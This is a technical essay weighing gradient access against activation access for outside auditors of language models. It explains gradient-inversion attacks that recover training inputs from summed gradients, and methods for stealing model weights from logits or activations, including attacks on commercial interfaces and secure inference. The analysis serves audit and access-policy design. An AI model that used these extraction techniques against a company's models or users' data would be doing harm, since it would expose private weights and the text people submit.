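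Steering also changes the model's internal state, usually by adding a vector to the activations. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (2024) instead multiplies activation vectors by learned numbers and finds that scaling a few influential vectors is often enough to make the model favour a different answer.

Having a weight gradient does not give an auditor the access needed to patch or steer a model's activations. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but it is a poor guide to the large changes that patching and steering often make. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points to patching experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15, which could take the model far outside its normal range of internal states.

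The same objection applies to read-only activation access. An auditor who may look at every activation but change none can't patch or steer the model either. The objection is therefore no reason to prefer activations to gradients, but it is a reason for access agreements to specify reading and changing separately. Charnock and colleagues make this distinction in their list of access methods, where a grey-box evaluator may "observe" how inputs change as they pass through the layers, and a white-box evaluator may "view and change" the model's internal states. Casper and colleagues don't separate the two. Their table of audit techniques puts latent-space attacks, which have to change activations, in the same access category as mechanistic interpretability, much of which only reads them.

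Permission to change weights can sometimes replace permission to change activations. If the last matrix of a block has a bias, adding a vector to that bias adds the same vector to the running vector at every token, which is what a simple steering vector does. An auditor who could set one bias per block could therefore steer the model without changing its activations directly. Ordinary fine-tuning access is less precise, because the auditor supplies training examples and the company's software determines how the weights change.

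### How well each signal works in practice

Even if the auditor can extract an activation from a gradient, it might be easier to work with activations from the start, or the raw gradient might be better for some purposes. Drechsel and Herbold's comparison helps to assess both possibilities because it tested activations, activation gradients and weight gradients on the same tasks.

The researchers chose a concept in advance for each task. Some concepts were semantic, such as gender, emotion or religion. Others were grammatical, such as singular and plural pronouns, or factual, such as the country a city is in. Some tasks were small reasoning problems, such as completing "key5 = white; k20 = green; key5 =" with "white". Every example paired the correct word with an alternative in the same context.

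For each type of signal, they tried two ways of turning the examples into a single direction. One is the contrastive mean, the average of the differences between the two words' signals. The other is a small network called an encoder-decoder, which compresses the signal into one number and then tries to reconstruct the difference between the two words from it. Drechsel and Herbold had earlier used this network in *GRADIEND* to find the weights behind gender, racial and religious bias. With three types of signal, this gave six methods.

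The detection score measured how well a direction identified the concept in new text. It was a method's worst result across several tests, including distinguishing the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts, so doing well on one test couldn't offset failing another. The intervention score was the average change in the target word's probability when the researchers strengthened or weakened the direction. They allowed only changes that kept the model's general language score to at least 99% of its original value.

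The table below averages their scores for eight of the tasks and five of the models: Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Qwen-3.5-2B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Detection scores are out of 100, and intervention scores are in percentage points.

| Signal | Contrastive mean: detection | Contrastive mean: intervention | Encoder-decoder: detection | Encoder-decoder: intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 94 | 5.5 | 74 | 6.2 |
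| Activation gradients | 88 | 12.5 | 82 | 8.9 |
| Weight gradients | 87 | 14.1 | 79 | 11.0 |

These scores match the pattern across all ten models and 15 tasks, where activations were best at detection and weight gradients at intervention. The differences between the gradient methods are less certain. When the direction contrasted two specific classes, the two weight-gradient methods were statistically indistinguishable from the average of activation gradients on intervention. When it contrasted one class with everything else, the average of weight gradients was clearly the best.

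The averages hide large differences between tasks. In Qwen-3.5-2B, all three contrastive means scored at least 99 for detection on a version of the John and Mary task. For intervention on the same task, activations scored 19.8, activation gradients 40.0 and weight gradients 49.0. In Mistral-7B, activations scored 91.4 for detecting whether a text was in English, French or German, and weight gradients scored 58.7. However, none of the contrastive means changed the model's behaviour by more than 1.2 points. Activations sometimes scored higher than weight gradients for intervention too, as they did for gender in Mistral-7B (37.6 against 24.9).

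Even a nearly perfect detector can be nearly useless for changing behaviour. Drechsel and Herbold also trained a logistic probe, a standard classifier that takes activations as input, and it detected concepts slightly better than the contrastive mean of activations. For gender in Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe scored 100 for detection, but adding its direction to the activations changed the target word's probability by only 0.9 points. The pretrained SAEs, which also use activations, had the lowest average intervention score of the methods in the main comparison, at about 5 points.

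One reason may be that a large activation doesn't necessarily have a large effect on the output. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues argue in *Features that Make a Difference* that SAEs trained on activation values alone tend to neglect features that have small values but strongly influence what the model does, so they also use gradients in training. On this evidence, gradients are a useful addition even for an auditor who already has every activation.

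For an auditor with read-only access, the detection scores matter most, and activations had a clear lead on those. The intervention scores came from changes such an auditor can't make: adding vectors to the model's internal state, for activations and activation gradients, and editing its weights, for weight gradients. The auditor could still use the gradients to decide what to ask the company to change, but the company would have to run the experiment.

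That lead doesn't show that an auditor with gradients would do worse, because Drechsel and Herbold read the activations directly from the model and didn't try to extract them from weight gradients. To match their activation results, an auditor with only gradients would have to recover the running vectors after each block, and the gradients don't contain those vectors' lengths.

The missing lengths might not matter much for the contrastive mean, which scores a new activation by its angle to the concept's direction, regardless of the activation's length. An auditor who knew the sign and the RMSnorm gains could remove the gains and recover the correct angle. The concept's direction would come out slightly differently without the lengths, because longer vectors count for more in an average.

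An auditor would also need more complete gradients than those in the study. For the eight larger models, Drechsel and Herbold kept only 1% of each weight gradient's entries, which saves memory but removes most of the numbers an auditor would divide to recover a layer input. Each gradient also combined all the tokens in a passage of up to 128 tokens, so an auditor would have to separate them to recover any one activation.

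## Whether a gradient summed over many tokens can be taken apart

Dividing out the error recovers a layer input only when the gradient comes from a single token, but training software sums the gradients of all the tokens in a prompt. Whether an auditor with access to gradients can also recover activations therefore depends mostly on whether they can separate that sum into each token's gradient.

### How the sum mixes the tokens

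Each token contributes its own outer product, so the gradient for a prompt of T tokens is:

G = d_1 a_1ᵀ + d_2 a_2ᵀ + … + d_T a_Tᵀ

If the errors are the columns of a matrix D and the inputs are the columns of a matrix A, the summed gradient is G = DAᵀ. Every row of G is a linear combination of the T inputs, so the rank of G is at most T. The rank can be lower, for example when a word repeats. In the first block of many models, a repeated word enters with the same vector each time, so its errors appear in the gradient only as a sum.

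Suppose a prompt has two tokens with inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) and errors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rows of the weight gradient G are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the bias gradient, which is the sum of the errors, is (1, 1). Suppose instead that the inputs were (2, 1.5) and (3, 1) and the errors were (2, 0) and (−1, 1). The first row of G is 2 × (2, 1.5) − (3, 1) = (1, 2), the second row is (3, 1), and the bias gradient is again (1, 1). An auditor can't tell these two cases apart from the weight and bias gradients. Dividing the first row by its entry in the bias gradient gives (1, 2) in both cases, but in the second case no token had that input.

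The same thing happens for any number of tokens. If M is any invertible T by T matrix, then:

G = DAᵀ = (DM)(M⁻¹Aᵀ)

An invertible matrix M can mix the errors while its inverse mixes the inputs, leaving their product unchanged. In the example, the rows of M are (2, −1) and (0, 1). *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the errors are linearly independent and the inputs are too, then for any other factorisation of this size, exactly one such matrix converts it into the true one. Recovering the true errors and inputs from the gradient therefore means finding that matrix.

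The matrix has T² entries, and the bias gradient reduces the number of unknowns by T because it fixes the sum of the errors. For 100 tokens, that leaves 9,900 unknown numbers, while the inputs to a layer of width 4,096 contain 409,600. G therefore rules out almost all possible inputs except the true ones and their mixtures. But the unknown numbers affect every vector, so the auditor can't read off even one input.

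The auditor can still find the span of the inputs, which is the set of all their linear combinations, because mixing doesn't change it. The auditor can then test whether a given vector could have been one of the inputs. Once the number of independent inputs reaches the width of the layer, the test is useless because every vector passes.

Rounding is also a bigger problem in a sum. A token with a small backpropagated error loses little to rounding when its gradient is stored separately, but in a sum its contribution is added to larger ones before rounding. Just below 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.004 apart, so a contribution of 0.001 to an entry of that size is mostly lost. If the company returns gradients in bf16, rounding can therefore erase the contributions of tokens to which the model gave a high probability, because their errors are much smaller than those of tokens to which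 it gave a low one.

### Separating a batch by its zeros

Privacy researchers have studied this problem in federated learning, where the sum usually runs over a batch of separate images or texts. The algebra is the same for the tokens of one prompt. Dimitrov and colleagues were the first to recover whole batches exactly without tampering with the model. Their method works on layers that feed a ReLU. No error passes back through an inactive neuron, so each example's error vector contains many zeros, about half of its entries in an untrained network. A mixture of several error vectors contains far fewer zeros.

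For a batch of T examples, the attack goes as follows:

1. Factor G into an m by T matrix L and a T by n matrix R, using the singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a product of simpler ones. The true errors are D = LQ and the true inputs are Aᵀ = Q⁻¹R, for an unknown mixing matrix Q.
2. Pick T − 1 rows of L at random and find the vector q that gives zero when multiplied by each of them. If one example's errors are zero in all of those rows, q is that example's column of Q, apart from its scale.
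3. Multiply L by q. A correct q gives an error vector with about half its entries zero, and a wrong one usually gives few zeros, so the attacker discards it.
4. Once there are T different columns, use the bias gradient to find their scales and compute the inputs as Q⁻¹R.

If more than T candidates survive, the attacker starts with those that give the most zeros, then swaps candidates so that the zeros in D better match the signs of the pre-activations Wa + b. These pre-activations must be negative or zero wherever the ReLU blocked the error.

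In the two-token example, L can be G itself. The first row, (1, 2), gives zero when multiplied by q = (2, −1), and Gq is then (0, 5). For the second row, (3, 1), q is (1, −3) and Gq is (−5, 0). Scaling these vectors so that they sum to the bias gradient, (1, 1), gives (0, 1) and (1, 0), the errors in the first case. But the method would give the same answer if the second case were true, because with only two rows, a zero that the method created looks the same as a zero from the ReLU. A real layer has hundreds or thousands of rows. With 20 examples and a layer of 400 neurons, a wrong q creates 19 zeros, while a correct one gives about 200.

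The drawback is that the search in step 2 needs many more samples as the batch grows. With 20 examples and half the errors zero, about one in 26,000 random choices of rows works. With 24 examples, about one in 350,000 does. In a network 200 neurons wide, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered 99% of batches of 20 images but only 63% of batches of 24, because more of the searches reached their limit of two billion samples. In a network 2,000 neurons wide, they recovered every batch of either size.

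The method can also recover vectors from inside the model, which are what an auditor wants. In an untrained six-layer network, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered the inputs of the first four layers for at least 99 of 100 batches. At the fifth layer, recovery timed out on 17 batches, although training the network for 5,000 steps cut the time per batch from 70 minutes to under one minute. In VGG16, a pretrained image network, the recovered inputs to the first linear layer had an average cosine similarity of 0.984 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. Noise about as large as a typical gradient entry degraded the recovered images but did not hide them.

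*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random search with dictionary learning, a family of methods for finding sparse vectors hidden in mixtures. It starts from a random q of length 1 and adjusts it to reduce the sum of the absolute values of Lq, which tends to produce zeros, then repeats this from a million starting points. For a layer of 4,000 neurons, it recovered every test batch of 150 images. It recovered 77% of batches of 210 with one optimisation method and 7% with another. The limit on batch size depends on the width of the layer. With 1,000 neurons, the better method recovered every batch of 65 but only 41% of batches of 100.

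### Separating text by its vocabulary

Text is also vulnerable because every token comes from a known vocabulary. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses the vocabulary to recover texts without finding the mixing matrix. It takes the gradient of the query projection in the first attention block and computes from it the span of that projection's inputs. It then computes the vector with which each token in the vocabulary would enter the block. If that vector lies in the span, up to rounding error, the token was probably in the batch. A token that was not in the batch is very unlikely to pass this test as long as the batch has fewer tokens than the layer has dimensions.

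The attacker next puts the tokens in order. In a causal model, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker can therefore build a text one token at a time, run each possible beginning through the first block, and check whether the result lies in the span from the second block's query gradient. For 32 texts with 391 tokens in total, the first check reduced GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 to fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second check reduced these to exactly the 32 correct ones.

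The width of the model's vectors also limits how many tokens a batch can contain before this attack fails. On GPT-2, whose vectors have 768 entries, Petrov and colleagues recovered about 98% of the words in short film-review sentences from batches of 32, but only about 3% from batches of 64, which contained too many tokens. On Llama-2 7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, they recovered 98% or more even from batches of 128. The attack needs a loss that depends on every token. Under next-word prediction, it misses the last token of each text because that token's error is always zero.

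*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) improves on these results for long texts. It first uses each attention head's part of the query gradient to rank likely tokens, then assembles the tokens into candidate sentences, preferring fluent ones. Finally, it computes the gradient that each candidate would produce and chooses a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. On batches of 16 film reviews in GPT-J-6B, its overlap score with the true texts was 76.4 out of 100, compared with 31.6 for DAGER, and it still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. DAGER did almost perfectly on a single review, so the main difficulty was the number of texts, not their length. An auditor can avoid this by submitting one text at a time, but each gradient will still combine the tokens of that text.

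### What the attackers know and the auditor does not

All these attackers have the model's weights and are trying to recover the data. Whether an auditor, who has the data but not the weights, could use the same attacks depends on which steps need the weights.

| Attack | Step | Weights it uses |
|---|---|---|
| *SPEAR* | Factor G, find error vectors by their zeros, set the scales | None |
| *SPEAR* | Choose among surplus candidates | W and b of the layer |
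| *SPEAR++* | Find error vectors by dictionary learning | None |
| *SPEAR++* | Choose among surplus candidates | W and b of the layer |
| *DAGER* | Compute the span of the inputs | None |
| *DAGER* | Test tokens against the span | Token embeddings |
| *DAGER* | Test beginnings of texts | Embeddings and the whole first block |
| *SOMP* | Rank tokens | Embeddings and query projections |
| *SOMP* | Build candidate sentences | Enough of the model to run them |
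| *SOMP* | Match candidates to the gradient | The whole model |

The text attacks are little use to an auditor, because most of their steps need the weights and they recover the words of the prompt, which the auditor already has. The attacks that look for zeros are more useful, because they need the weights only to choose among the final candidates. Without the weights, an auditor would have to choose the candidates with the most zeros. Dimitrov and colleagues found that this usually gets most of the batch right, but that it can miss an example whose errors have fewer zeros and becomes less reliable as batches grow. The method also returns the inputs in no particular order, so the auditor would have to match them to tokens.

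Attackers who control the weights can avoid the mixing problem. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* (Wang, Lee and Lei, 2023) proves that one gradient is enough to identify a whole batch if the attacker sets the weights to suitable random values. In a two-layer network, the attacker multiplies the gradient at each hidden neuron by a cubic function of that neuron's weights and averages the results. The average is close to a sum of three-way products, in which each example's vector appears three times. If those vectors are linearly independent, the sum can be split into such products in only one way, whereas a sum of outer products can be split in many. The auditor can't compute this average without knowing each neuron's weights.

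In *ARES*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead have the server set the biases of a linear layer so that different examples activate different neurons. Dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient then recovers the layer input of any example that alone activates that neuron. Auditors can't set the biases, but choosing the text can also leave only one token with a nonzero error.

### Choosing the text to keep tokens apart

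None of these papers studies an auditor who chooses the text but doesn't have the weights. The rest of this section is a deduction from the chain rule and the design of causal transformers, and has not been tested by experiment.

The simplest choice is a text of two tokens. Under the standard loss, the model makes one scored prediction, at the first token, so only that token gets an error. Almost every weight matrix then has a gradient of rank one, and the auditor can recover its input, although the scale remains unknown if there is no bias. The query and key projections are the exceptions. Their gradients are zero because the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is fixed at one. The auditor can still recover their input from the value projection, which has the same input.

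Scoring only the first prediction in a longer text gives the same result. Later tokens can't affect that prediction, so their errors are zero at every layer. But an auditor usually wants to know how the model represents a word in context, and no context comes before the first token. If the company's software puts a start marker before every prompt, the first position holds that marker instead of the auditor's word.

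To study later tokens, the auditor needs a gradient for one prediction at a time. If the company doesn't allow a custom loss, the auditor can get this gradient by subtraction. Suppose each word is one token and the auditor submits "The cat sat" and then "The cat sat down". The extra word doesn't change the earlier predictions, so the loss for the longer text equals the loss for the shorter one plus the loss for predicting "down". Subtracting the first gradient from the second therefore gives the gradient for predicting "down". If the software averages the loss over predictions, the auditor first has to multiply the first gradient by 2 and the second by 3, the number of predictions in each text. Subtraction makes rounding errors larger relative to the result, so a custom loss would be better where the company permits one.

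This is enough to separate the tokens in the last block, where no attention step follows the feed-forward matrices. If the loss scores only the prediction at "sat", the feed-forward matrices get an error only at "sat", so their gradients have rank one. The gradients of the attention output and query projections also have rank one, because the attention outputs and queries at other tokens don't affect the prediction at "sat". The auditor can repeat this for every token and recover all the inputs to these matrices, except for their scales, which earlier methods have to determine.

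The key and value projections in the last block still get errors at every token that "sat" can attend to. But they have the same inputs as the query projection, which the auditor now knows. If those inputs are independent, the auditor can solve for the errors:

D = GA(AᵀA)⁻¹

Here A contains the known inputs, and the formula is ordinary linear regression. In the two-token example, knowing that the inputs were (1, 2) and (3, 1) gives the errors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which rules out the other case.

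### What stays mixed in earlier blocks

In layers before the last block, scoring only one prediction can still leave several tokens mixed in the gradient. Later attention steps carry information from "The" and "cat" to "sat", so errors from the prediction at "sat" flow back to all three. Tokens after "sat" have zero error, which helps the auditor. The gradient for the first prediction contains only the first input, the gradient for the second contains the first two, and so on.

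Suppose the auditor has recovered (1, 2) as the first token's input, and the gradient for the second prediction is the one in the example, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 1) and bias gradient (1, 1). If both tokens had the input (1, 2), both rows of G would be (1, 2). Subtracting that from G leaves the rows (0, 0) and (2, −1). The second token's input must therefore be:

a_2 = (1, 2) + s(2, −1)

for some number s other than zero. The true value is s = 1, which gives (3, 1). But s = 0.5 gives (2, 1.5), and the errors (1, −1) and (0, 2) then produce the same G and the same bias gradient. One number is still missing.

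Normalisation can help recover the second of two tokens' inputs when the first is known. If both inputs come from the same RMSnorm and the auditor knows its gains, removing the gains leaves two vectors of equal length, which lie on a sphere. The straight line through them crosses the sphere only at those two points, so if one crossing is the first token's vector, the other must be the second token's. This would work for a start marker followed by one word, provided the layer has a bias.

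For the third token, the auditor knows only that the vector lies on a plane, rather than on a line, and the plane meets the sphere in a circle of possible vectors. The number of unknowns grows with each token. The table gives the totals for 100 tokens at one layer before the last block, assuming the inputs are independent and the auditor knows nothing else about the errors.

| What the auditor has | Unknown numbers |
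|---|---|
| One gradient for all predictions | 10,000 |
| The same, with its bias gradient | 9,900 |
| A separate gradient for each prediction | 5,050 |
| The same, with bias gradients | 4,950 |
| The same, with known RMSnorm gains before the layer | 4,851 |

Trying different target words doesn't reduce these totals, because it changes only the errors, and the same mixtures of inputs still fit every gradient.

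A ReLU can make a summed gradient easier to take apart, because a neuron's error is zero on every token where the neuron is inactive. Suppose a neuron in a feed-forward block is inactive on "The" and "cat" and active on "sat". The first two tokens then add nothing to its row in the gradient of the first feed-forward matrix, so the row is just the input at "sat" multiplied by one error. The neuron's bias gradient equals that error, and dividing the row by it recovers the input. The auditor needs no search or weights to do this, and knows which token the input belongs to.

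For each token, the method needs at least one neuron that becomes active for the first time at that token. In a block with 16,384 neurons, if each were active on a random tenth of tokens, about nine would become active for the first time at the 50th token and about one at the 70th. If each were active on a random half of tokens, the auditor would start to run out of such neurons at about the 14th token. Real neurons don't behave independently, so these figures are only a rough guide.

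Beyond that point, the auditor can combine neurons. Across all the predictions, one neuron's rows span the inputs of the tokens on which it was active. If the inputs are independent, the spans of two neurons overlap only in the span of the inputs that activated both. The auditor can keep adding neurons until the overlap is a single direction, that of one token's input. Choosing the predictions separately therefore avoids the long random search in SPEAR, but requires one gradient per token.

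But many recent models use gated feed-forward blocks with smooth functions that rarely give exact zeros, so the auditor can't separate the inputs before the last block without other information about them. For example, the auditor can find the span of the first 50 tokens' inputs but can't apply a probe to the 50th token, because the probe needs that token's own vector.

A company could avoid this problem by returning each token's input and error separately, since its software has both before it sums their outer products. It could also give the auditor the activations along with the summed gradient. The auditor would then know A and, if the inputs were independent, could use the regression formula to find every token's error at that layer. Activation access therefore makes the summed gradient much more informative in layers where the gradient can't replace the activations.

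## The view that activations alone already give the weights away

A linear layer's weights determine how its inputs become its outputs, so anyone who can read enough of both can calculate the weights with ordinary algebra. On this view, a company that lets an auditor read activations has already put its weights at risk, and providing gradients as well adds little risk. This is a reply to Charnock and colleagues, who warned that activations and gradients together make a model easier to reverse engineer. The algebra is exact for a single layer, but how well the argument holds in practice depends on which activations the company returns and how precise they are. Attacks that use only a model's outputs show how much an outsider can learn without any activations.

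### What outputs alone reveal

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the output projection matrix U of two OpenAI models through the public interface, apart from one remaining ambiguity. Their attack works because the final hidden vector h has far fewer entries than the list of logits. In LLaMA 7B, h has 4,096 entries and there are 32,000 logits. Since the logits are Uh, every list of logits is a combination of U's 4,096 columns. An attacker who collects logits for random prompts will find that after 4,096 prompts, each new list is a combination of the earlier ones. Counting the independent lists reveals the model's width, which is the number of entries in h. For Pythia-1.4B, whose width is 2,048, the count was 2,047.

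The same logits also give U, but only up to multiplication by an unknown n by n matrix G, where n is the width. The attacker obtains UG and can't tell it from U, because UG with the hidden vector G⁻¹h produces the same logits as U with h. In the toy model, h = (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3). A matrix with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2) gives the same logits if the hidden vector is (1, 1). For LLaMA 7B, U has 131 million entries, and G leaves 16.8 million numbers undetermined.

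Carlini and colleagues proved that no attack on the outputs alone can remove this ambiguity completely. A company could rotate every vector that passes between the blocks, adjust all the weights to match, and get a model with a different U and identical outputs. Normalisation rules out changes that alter the lengths of vectors, which in principle determines about half of the numbers in G. However, Carlini and colleagues had no efficient way to find those numbers.

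After allowing for G, the matrices recovered from six open models had typical errors between 0.00003 and 0.0006, compared with 0.02 for a random matrix. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the logits of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a reference token. The attack cost $4 on OpenAI's ada model and $12 on babbage. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width and estimated that recovering the full matrix would cost $2,000 or $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond one layer, because of the nonlinear functions in the rest of the model.

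Researchers have since recovered deeper layers from outputs alone by assuming that the attacker can feed the model any vectors, not just the embeddings of real tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this for a single attention head. With a one-token input, the attention weight must be 1, so the output depends only on the value weights. With two tokens, the attacker can calculate the attention weight from the output and undo the softmax, which leaves a linear equation in the query and key weights. The number of queries grows with the square of the width.

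Several heads are harder to recover, because the attacker sees only their sum, and different weights can produce the same sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate the heads by repeating a token once, twice and so on. The output is then a sum of fractions, one per head, each depending on the number of copies in a known way. After merging any heads that always attend identically, they need 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries for H heads and width d. For 8 heads and a width of 256, that is about 2.1 million queries, each returning one number. The guarantee of exact recovery assumes exact arithmetic.

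*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) recovers an entire block, with its attention heads, feed-forward matrices, two RMSNorms and two residual connections. The attacker chooses the input vectors and sees only the last token's output. The attacker first finds the combined effect of all the heads' value and output projections. For a one-token input, this is all that attention contributes, so the attacker can calculate the vector that enters the feed-forward part and, by subtraction, the vector that leaves it. These pairs determine the feed-forward weights. The attacker then works backwards from the block's outputs to the attention outputs, separates the heads, and adjusts all the estimates together. Much of this work reconstructs internal vectors that access to activations would provide directly.

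The largest blocks had a width of 256, eight heads and 1,024 neurons. Recovering the ReLU version, which had 788,224 parameters, took 0.47 queries per parameter. Recovering the gated version, which had 1,049,088, took as few as 0.26. Each query returned 256 numbers, so the attacker still collected at least 65 numbers per parameter. All 72 runs succeeded, with errors that depended on the number format the block used.

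| Number format | Largest output error, all blocks | Worst neuron, largest ReLU block | Worst attention head, largest ReLU block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16-bit (fp16) | 0.0011 | 0.012 | 0.0014 |
| 16-bit (bf16) | 0.0082 | 0.031 | 0.011 |

These are relative errors, so in bf16 the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's, while the weights of the worst neuron were off by about 3%.

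The setting is still far from a deployed language model. The weights were random, not trained, and the block had no positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens. A deployed model has dozens of blocks, and its users can submit only tokens. Zheng and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had extracted several blocks at once a month earlier, but from small synthetic models that ran in 128-bit arithmetic and returned the final running vector at every token.

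### Solving for a layer from its inputs and outputs

Activation access can remove the nonlinear functions from the problem. Suppose an auditor reads both the input a and the output z of a linear layer at T token positions. If the inputs are the columns of a matrix A and the outputs are the columns of a matrix Z, and the layer has no bias, then:

Z = WA

If A has n independent columns, where n is now the number of entries in a, the auditor can use those n positions to find W:

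W = ZA⁻¹

With more than n positions, linear regression gives the best fit:

W = ZAᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

For a layer with a bias, the auditor adds an extra entry of 1 to every input and normally needs n + 1 positions.

As a small example, let the rows of W be (2, −1) and (1, 3). The inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1) produce the outputs (0, 7) and (5, 6). An auditor who sees these four vectors can write two equations for the first row of W:

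w₁ + 2w₂ = 0 and 3w₁ + w₂ = 5

The only solution is (2, −1). The second entries of the outputs give the second row in the same way.

The same calculation applies to a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. Each row of W has 4,096 unknown weights, and each token position gives one equation for every row. In exact arithmetic, 4,096 positions with independent inputs therefore determine all 16.8 million weights. A single prompt of 4,096 tokens could be enough. In the first block, a repeated word often enters with the same vector, so the auditor would need 4,096 different tokens. In later blocks, the context makes the vectors differ.

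The same text also works for every layer, since the model computes all its activations in one forward pass. The number of positions needed therefore depends on the layer with the most inputs, not on the number of layers. In a model whose feed-forward blocks have 16,384 neurons, 16,384 positions would be enough for every linear layer. In the largest gated block that Zheng and colleagues attacked, no layer has more than 1,024 inputs, so 1,024 positions would replace their 268,088 queries if the attacker could read the inputs and outputs of every layer.

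The auditor doesn't need to choose special inputs either, as long as they are independent. This makes theft hard to spot, because an honest auditor who trains a probe also collects thousands of activations from ordinary text.

### The last layer

An auditor who can read the hidden vector h as well as the logits does not face the ambiguity that Carlini and colleagues found. The unknown matrix G arises because the attacker can't see h. In the toy model, the false matrix with rows (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 2) produces the observed logits only if h is (1, 1), and the auditor can see that h is (2, 1). If another prompt gives the hidden vector (1, 1) and the logits (1, 1, 2), the two prompts together determine U.

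If the interface returns log-probabilities instead of logits, the auditor can recover U only up to a single vector added to every row, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. The auditor can set the first row to zero and solve for the differences between the other rows and the first. The resulting matrix gives exactly the same probabilities as the original. At a width of 4,096, this leaves 4,096 numbers undetermined, compared with 16.8 million when h is hidden.

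*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested this case on text classifiers made of BERT, a public language model, with a private linear layer on top. When the developer had trained only the top layer, the attacker could compute h by running the public BERT on the same text. The interface returned log-probabilities. For BERT-base, which has a width of 768, the attacker needed 769 queries to copy a classifier that labelled sentences as positive or negative. The copy gave the same answer as the original on every test input. A task with three possible labels took about twice as many queries as the width, and the copy again agreed with the original on every test input.

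When the developer had also fine-tuned BERT, the public version gave only an approximation of h. Agreement fell to 83% on the two-label task and 44% on the three-label task, even with more queries. The drop shows how much the method depends on accurate inputs. An auditor with activation access avoids this problem because the company supplies the true h. For the same reason, a company can't count on the same protection from fine-tuning if its interface returns the fine-tuned model's own vectors.

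### Conditioning and rounding

The counts so far assume exact arithmetic, but a real interface returns rounded numbers. Whether rounding matters depends on how different the inputs are from one another.

The row (2, −1) from the earlier example gives outputs of 0 and 5 for the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 1). If rounding changes the second output to 5.001, the solution becomes (2.0004, −1.0002), which is hardly different. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the true outputs are 1 and 0.99. If the second output changes to 0.991, the solution becomes (1.9, −0.9). The same error of 0.001 moves each weight by 0.1 here, because the attacker has to infer one of the weights from a difference of only 0.01 between the inputs.

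The condition number measures this effect. It is the largest singular value of A divided by the smallest, where the singular values measure how far the inputs extend in different directions. When the attacker solves for the weights, a relative error in the outputs can grow by up to this factor. The condition number is about 2.6 for the first pair of inputs and about 400 for the second. Rounding to bf16 can change a number by up to 0.4%, so with a condition number of 100, the error in the recovered weights could reach 40%.

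Attackers can reduce the effect of rounding errors by collecting more positions than the minimum, because the regression averages the errors out. If the errors are independent, four times as many positions roughly halve the error in the weights. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues therefore recommend more than the theoretical minimum of n + 1 queries. A layer running in bf16 also multiplies the input after it has been rounded, so if the interface returns that stored vector, only Z contains rounding error.

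Extra positions don't reveal how U acts on a direction that never appears in the inputs. Carlini and colleagues examined GPT-2 Small's final hidden vectors, which have 768 entries each, across 10,000 queries and found only 757 independent directions at the model's default precision. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 appeared, about a dozen of them very faintly. An auditor who reads these vectors at the default precision can't determine how U acts on the 11 missing directions. But if the model never uses those directions, they don't affect its outputs, and a thief can make a working copy without that information.

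An attacker might also be able to remove the remaining error, because large production models often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits it to 16 or 256 values before scaling. Carlini and colleagues suggest that this limit could in principle identify the true U among all the matrices UG, but finding it means searching over G, a type of problem that is very hard in general. With activations there is no G to search over, so an attacker who knew the allowed values could round each estimated weight to the nearest one. This would recover the weight exactly if the error were less than half the gap between allowed values.

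### An attack on two small language models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) solved for the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2 from activations in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. Secure inference uses cryptography to hide a client's text from the company running the model, and the company's weights from the client. Nonlinear functions cause most of the delay, so some designs let the client calculate them on unencrypted activations. The client then sees the input and output vectors of the linear layers, but the company shuffles the entries of each vector into a new random order as a defence.

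The attack sends the same prompt repeatedly. Each run produces the values in a different order, and they vary slightly because the cryptographic software rounds numbers partly at random. The attacker then matches each entry to the closest value in a reference vector. In the layers that Li and colleagues examined, this matched more than 98% of the entries correctly. The attacker never learns the original order, so the recovered matrices have their rows and columns rearranged. If the rearrangement is consistent from layer to layer, it only renumbers the neurons and doesn't change the model's behaviour.

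Li and colleagues set the number of queries at 16 times the model's largest dimension, which meant 32,768 queries for Pythia-70m (largest dimension 2,048) and about 49,000 for GPT-2 (3,072). They estimated that either attack would cost less than one dollar at commercial prices, because the attacker can use a prompt that gets a one-word answer and each query returns vectors from every layer. In most layers, the difference between the recovered and original weights, measured by the L1 norm, was between 0.0001 and 0.01.

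They then compared the perplexity of the copies and the originals on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity rises as a model gives lower probabilities to the correct next tokens.

| Version | Perplexity, Pythia-70m | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Copy | 44.46 | 47.92 |
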